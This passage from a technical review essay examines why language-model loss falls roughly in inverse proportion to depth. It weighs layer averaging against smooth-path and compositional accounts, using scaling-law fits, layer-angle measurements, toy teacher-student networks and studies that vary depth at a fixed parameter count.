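The comparison also covers a narrow range of depths. The 80-layer model is only a quarter deeper than the 64-layer one, whereas Bogdan's large model has nearly three times as many layers as the small one. This comparison would miss a reorganisation that happens between 28 and 64 layers. The match along the diagonal between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B covers part of that gap, but it only shows that the two models have similar activations, which they may use differently.

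A control experiment suggests that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on the model's ability. Han and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and found a clear division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning. The model can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. It also dates from 2019 and had far less training than the other models, so the missing divisions could be due to its size, its depth or its training.

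## Why loss falls in inverse proportion to depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers do the same job in similar, imperfect ways, and that a deeper model does better because more of the errors cancel out. This could explain why larger models improve, if they do spread the same work over more layers.

Their evidence concerns loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. They ask how average loss depends on the number of layers, because different uses for an added layer should produce different curves of loss against depth.

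### Three accounts of an added layer

In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those below it. A deeper model would repeat the shallower model's early layers at the same layer numbers and add new ones on top. The benefit of an extra layer would depend on how much of the data needs another level of abstraction, so this account doesn't predict a particular curve. Some theories predict that the loss due to limited depth falls exponentially.

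In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from the input to the prediction, much as a computer simulates a planet's orbit in short straight steps. A model with $L$ layers takes $L$ steps, each covering $1/L$ of the path. Because the path bends, each step has an error proportional to $1/L^2$. If all the errors point the same way, the total error is proportional to $1/L$. If they are independent, their squares add, so the square of the total error is proportional to $L \times 1/L^4 = 1/L^3$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so it should fall as $1/L^2$ in the worst case and typically as $1/L^3$.

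In ensemble averaging, every layer attempts the whole transformation and adds $1/L$ of its attempt to the residual stream. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the error of layer $l$'s attempt, with an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the combined error is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l\right) = \frac{1}{L^2}\,(L s^2) = \frac{s^2}{L}$$

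The loss again grows with the squared error, so it falls as $1/L$. Going from 28 layers to 48 multiplies this part of the loss by 28/48, or 0.58.

| Use of an added layer | Loss due to limited depth | Left after going from 28 to 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Composing new features | Depends on the data | No fixed prediction |
| Finer steps on a smooth path | $1/L^3$ (worst case $1/L^2$) | 20% (34%) |
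| Averaging out errors | $1/L$ | 58% |

Finer steps and averaging are both versions of stretching, and either fits the diagonal match between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B.

The averaging result depends heavily on the layers making different mistakes. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for an average of $L$ predictors whose errors may be related:

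$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer and $C$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. If $A$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, the loss falls by 42% from 28 to 48 layers. If $C$ is 0.2, it falls by only 5%, because averaging does not remove an error that all the layers share.

### Fitting depth and width separately

Limited depth is only one source of loss. Liu and colleagues write the total as

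$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

where $m$ is the model's width, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L_0$ is the loss that would remain in a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a 28-layer model has a loss of 2.0, of which 0.1 comes from limited depth. With 48 layers and everything else unchanged, the 0.1 shrinks to 0.058 and the total to 1.958, an improvement of about 2%. As Liu and colleagues note in their conference summary, even doubling the depth only halves this one source of error.

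To estimate the exponents, they needed many models that vary in both width and depth. Most open model families have too few, so they used results that other researchers had reconstructed from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. They left out the 40 points with the highest loss, which didn't follow the same power law, and fitted the remaining 203. The fitted exponents were 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for training data. The formula's predictions differed from the measured loss by 0.4% on average and were equally accurate on points held out of the fit.

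An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is compatible with averaging and well below the 3 that a well-trained model on a smooth path should reach. But the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so "inverse proportion" is a rough description. When Liu and colleagues refitted random resamples of the same 203 points, they got a much more precise 1.01 ± 0.02. This is strange because resampled estimates should centre on the original estimate, and 1.2 is more than nine standard deviations from their mean. Perhaps the repeated fits stopped close to shared starting values. The wider range seems safer to use.

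Depth and width are also hard to separate in this data. In the Chinchilla models, depth grows roughly as width to the power of 0.67. Along that trend, a loss term that falls as $1/m^{0.98}$ also falls as about $1/L^{1.46}$, close to the depth term. Only models that are unusually deep or shallow for their width can separate the two terms in the fit. The ± 0.3 reflects this difficulty, but only if the effects of width and depth are additive. Liu and colleagues leave out terms that combine the two, and acknowledge that such terms may matter, especially in small models.

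With both exponents at 1, models use their parameters best when width and depth grow in proportion. The two loss terms then fall as the number of parameters to the power of −1/3, close to the −0.34 that the Chinchilla study reported. Since the exponents come from the same study, this agreement is a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

### What "similar" layers have in common

Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Meta's 2022 OPT models, using about 2 million tokens of web text.

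In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn the vector by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers between them turn it by roughly 26 degrees each. For 99.6% of tokens, these middle layers make updates of about the same size. The remaining 0.4% hardly change in the middle of the model, and the examples the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Liu and colleagues would expect simple tokens to stop changing early if layers composed increasingly abstract features, but almost no tokens do.

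In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers rotate the hidden state by a smaller angle, on average roughly proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth. If every layer added an unrelated vector of equal length, the average angle would fall only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so training probably contributes to the trend. The $1/L$ scaling is consistent with both smaller steps and averaging across layers.

To choose between these two, they measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers. On a smooth path, neighbouring updates should point in nearly the same direction. In the language models, the angle between them is often closer to a right angle.

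Layers can be similar even when their updates point in different directions, because the updates can share a part that remains when their individual errors average out. Suppose each update consists of a shared part of length 1 and an individual error of length 3, with the errors at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between any two updates is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Averaging over 48 layers leaves the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the error to $3/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.43.

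However, layers that write different new features would also produce updates at nearly right angles. Csordás and colleagues interpreted right angles between a layer's output and the residual stream as a sign of new features. The angles are therefore evidence against a smooth path but do little to distinguish averaging from composition. Early stopping isn't a decisive test of composition either. A model could finish its work on an easy token at layer 10, then use the later layers at that position to prepare information for other tokens. Liu and colleagues concede that their measurements describe the layers' updates statistically and can't show what any one layer does.

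### Small networks with a known target

They also trained small residual "student" networks, with 6 to 48 blocks and no attention, to imitate a "teacher" network with 128 blocks. Because they built the teacher, they could choose the kind of path the students had to learn. A teacher that repeats one block 128 times moves its vector along a smooth path. A teacher with independent random weights in every block moves the vector in something like a random walk, which a student can't follow in fewer, larger steps.

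With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell as a power of depth, with an exponent close to 1. Their blocks made updates of equal size that shrank as $1/L$, and neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles, as in the language models. With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to 3 by the end, as the theory predicts.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing the students' design. They gave each block a second MLP so that it could estimate the direction of the path halfway through a step, a standard way to simulate smooth motion more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 for the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 for the random-walk teacher. Making the same comparison in language models would be a good way to test the averaging account, because the test wouldn't rely on a single exponent.

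In one important exception, the exponent stayed near 1 in the original runs when the smooth teacher's output was sharply peaked on a few options. Longer training tended to raise the exponent, but very slowly, and the students didn't converge within the available computing budget. Liu and colleagues conclude that imperfect training can also produce inverse-depth scaling on a smooth path. They consider this an unlikely explanation for language models because they are interested in loss after training has converged. But next-token predictions are often sharply peaked, and it is hard to know whether a language model has converged in the relevant sense. The right angles between neighbouring updates are stronger evidence against a smooth path than the exponent is.

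None of the teachers was built from distinct steps that depend on one another, so the experiments compare averaging with smooth paths but do not test composition. The evidence on composition comes from the angles.

### Another way to get the same exponent

Peng and colleagues, whose team includes three of the same researchers, show that a power law in depth can arise without averaging. Suppose the loss from each feature of the data falls exponentially with depth, as $e^{-L/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the depth that the feature needs. If a few features are easy and a long tail need more and more layers, the exponentials can add up to a power law. When the features that need depth $\tau$ account for a share of the loss proportional to $1/\tau^2$, the total falls as $1/L$, the same rate that averaging gives.

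This happened in small models with linear attention, a simplified form that can't concentrate on a few tokens. The task was to infer a rule from labelled examples and apply it to a new one. The models needed only a few layers to learn the strongest features but far more to learn the weaker ones. The exponent ranged from 1.12 to 3.31, depending on the data. The lowest value is well within the uncertainty of the Chinchilla fit, although these models use added layers for features that earlier layers haven't resolved.

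Results from models with ordinary attention support the averaging explanation. Peng and colleagues gave these models a harder task, in which they had to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. The loss above a fixed floor fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, whatever the structure of the data. Each layer found the right examples only approximately, and the layers' mistakes partly cancelled.

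But in the main version of this model, every layer works on the same fixed examples and contributes $1/L$ of the answer. This design makes the model an ensemble, so the experiment shows more about how averaging works than about whether language models do it. When Peng and colleagues let layers change the examples for later layers, the loss still fell roughly as $1/L$ on the two-example task. On a version of the task that averaged 16 examples, extra depth didn't help. They caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

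### Groups of layers

A language model's early and late layers do different work, so averaging across the whole model can't be literally right. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form functional groups, each with its own job, and that the layers within a group average out one another's errors. Adding layers would enlarge every group in proportion, so relative breadth and the order of the stages would stay the same, as stretching predicts. Losing one layer from a large group should do little harm, which fits models' tolerance to layer removal.

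To look for such groups, they gave Pythia models the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer at a time. In Pythia 12B, the answer recovered when they restored the name's tokens in an earlier group of layers or the word "downtown" in a later group. The recovery varied from layer to layer within each group, which they interpret as a sign that the layers hold many noisy copies of the same knowledge.

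This doesn't show that many layers perform the same computation. A restored vector contains everything the layers up to that point have added, so if layer 8 retrieved the fact, restoring the vector after layer 9 or 10 could work just as well.

The claim that groups grow with depth is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tried six sizes of Pythia, but the five smaller models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise, so they could not measure the trend within one family. Instead, they compared Pythia 12B by eye with published results for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX 20B, and judged that the groups cover roughly the same share of each model.

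### What average loss can miss

Reasoning may depend on tokens too rare to affect the average loss much. Suppose one token in a thousand needs a step that only a deeper model can carry out, and the added depth lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 37%, which could decide whether a solution succeeds, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. For a model with a loss of about 2, that is 0.1%, a quarter of the typical error of Liu and colleagues' fit. Averaging could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement in loss even if composition explained much of the improvement in reasoning.

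Averaging across layers could also produce a larger gain on hard problems, though, so such a gain doesn't prove composition. Peng and colleagues compared a 1-layer and a 256-layer model on 10,240 sets of examples. The 1-layer model was slightly more accurate at its best, but the 256-layer model made far fewer large errors. If each layer fails on different cases, averaging helps most where a single layer would have failed badly.

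### Varying depth at a fixed number of parameters

Training models that are deeper but narrower gives more direct evidence about depth. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* for models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They kept the attention parts the same and narrowed the MLPs to offset the parameters added by extra layers.

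Deeper models predicted text better, but the gains shrank quickly. The best depths for the three model sizes were 5, 12 and 24 layers, and beyond those depths the MLPs became too narrow. Gains also shrink quickly under a $1/L$ law. Going from 1 layer to 2 removes half of the one-layer model's depth-related loss, while going from 12 to 24 removes only about 4% of that loss.

They then fine-tuned the models on tasks with new combinations of familiar parts, such as interpreting "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when the fine-tuning data had it only as a subject. Deeper models did better even when Petty and colleagues started from checkpoints that predicted text equally well, so depth had some benefit that average loss didn't capture. But on three of the four tasks, the benefit levelled off after two to six layers. Even the deepest models failed when the sentence structure was new, such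 as when clauses were nested more deeply than in training. Handling new structures is closer to multi-step reasoning than placing a familiar word in a new position is, so the study gives little support to the idea that depth alone teaches a model to compose steps.

Two studies from 2026 use larger models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters, and finds the deeper one consistently better. It doesn't establish where the benefit of added depth ends, and nine layers is very few for a model of this size.

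*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared much deeper models, with 256 and 64 layers, at 3 billion parameters. The paper lists them as 512 and 128 layers because it counts attention parts and MLPs separately. The shallower, wider model had the lower training loss. Average benchmark scores were close, but the deeper model did better on GSM8K and MMLU. The GSM8K result suggests that lower loss does not always mean better reasoning.

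The comparison is imperfect because the deeper model trained with twice the peak learning rate, and because MMLU tests knowledge as much as reasoning. Chen and Wei also found that changing how layers combine and normalise their outputs raised the deeper model's GSM8K score from 38.1 to 43.8 at the same depth, so performance depends on how well the layers can be trained as well as on how many there are.

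Looped models also separate depth from parameters, by using the same layers repeatedly. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a one-layer model solved 24.5% of synthetic maths problems, where guessing would give about 14%. Two passes through the layer raised this to 52.3%, four to 69.9% and eight to 73.2%, the same as a model with eight different layers. The later passes must be using the results of earlier ones. Simple averaging doesn't explain the gains well, because a layer that made the same attempt on each pass would also repeat its errors. However, these models trained only on problems that require several steps.

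Deeper models aren't always better at reasoning tasks, either. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) tests latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal vectors instead of writing them as words. At a fixed number of parameters, wide models with 2 or 4 layers exceeded 90% accuracy, while narrow ones with 8 or 12 layers scored 10 to 20 points lower. Adding layers to models that were too narrow didn't make up for the missing width, and the best of them reached 68.3%. Extra steps help little if the vectors are too small to hold the intermediate results.

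A better test would vary depth at a fixed number of parameters and measure loss separately for questions with different numbers of steps. If layers average, loss should fall gradually, as $1/L$, for every kind of question. If layers compose steps, loss on four-step questions should stay high until the model has enough layers for four steps, then fall sharply, at a greater depth than for two-step questions. Yao and colleagues' small models behaved more like this, needing more layers for each additional hop, but they were trained on multi-hop questions rather than ordinary text.
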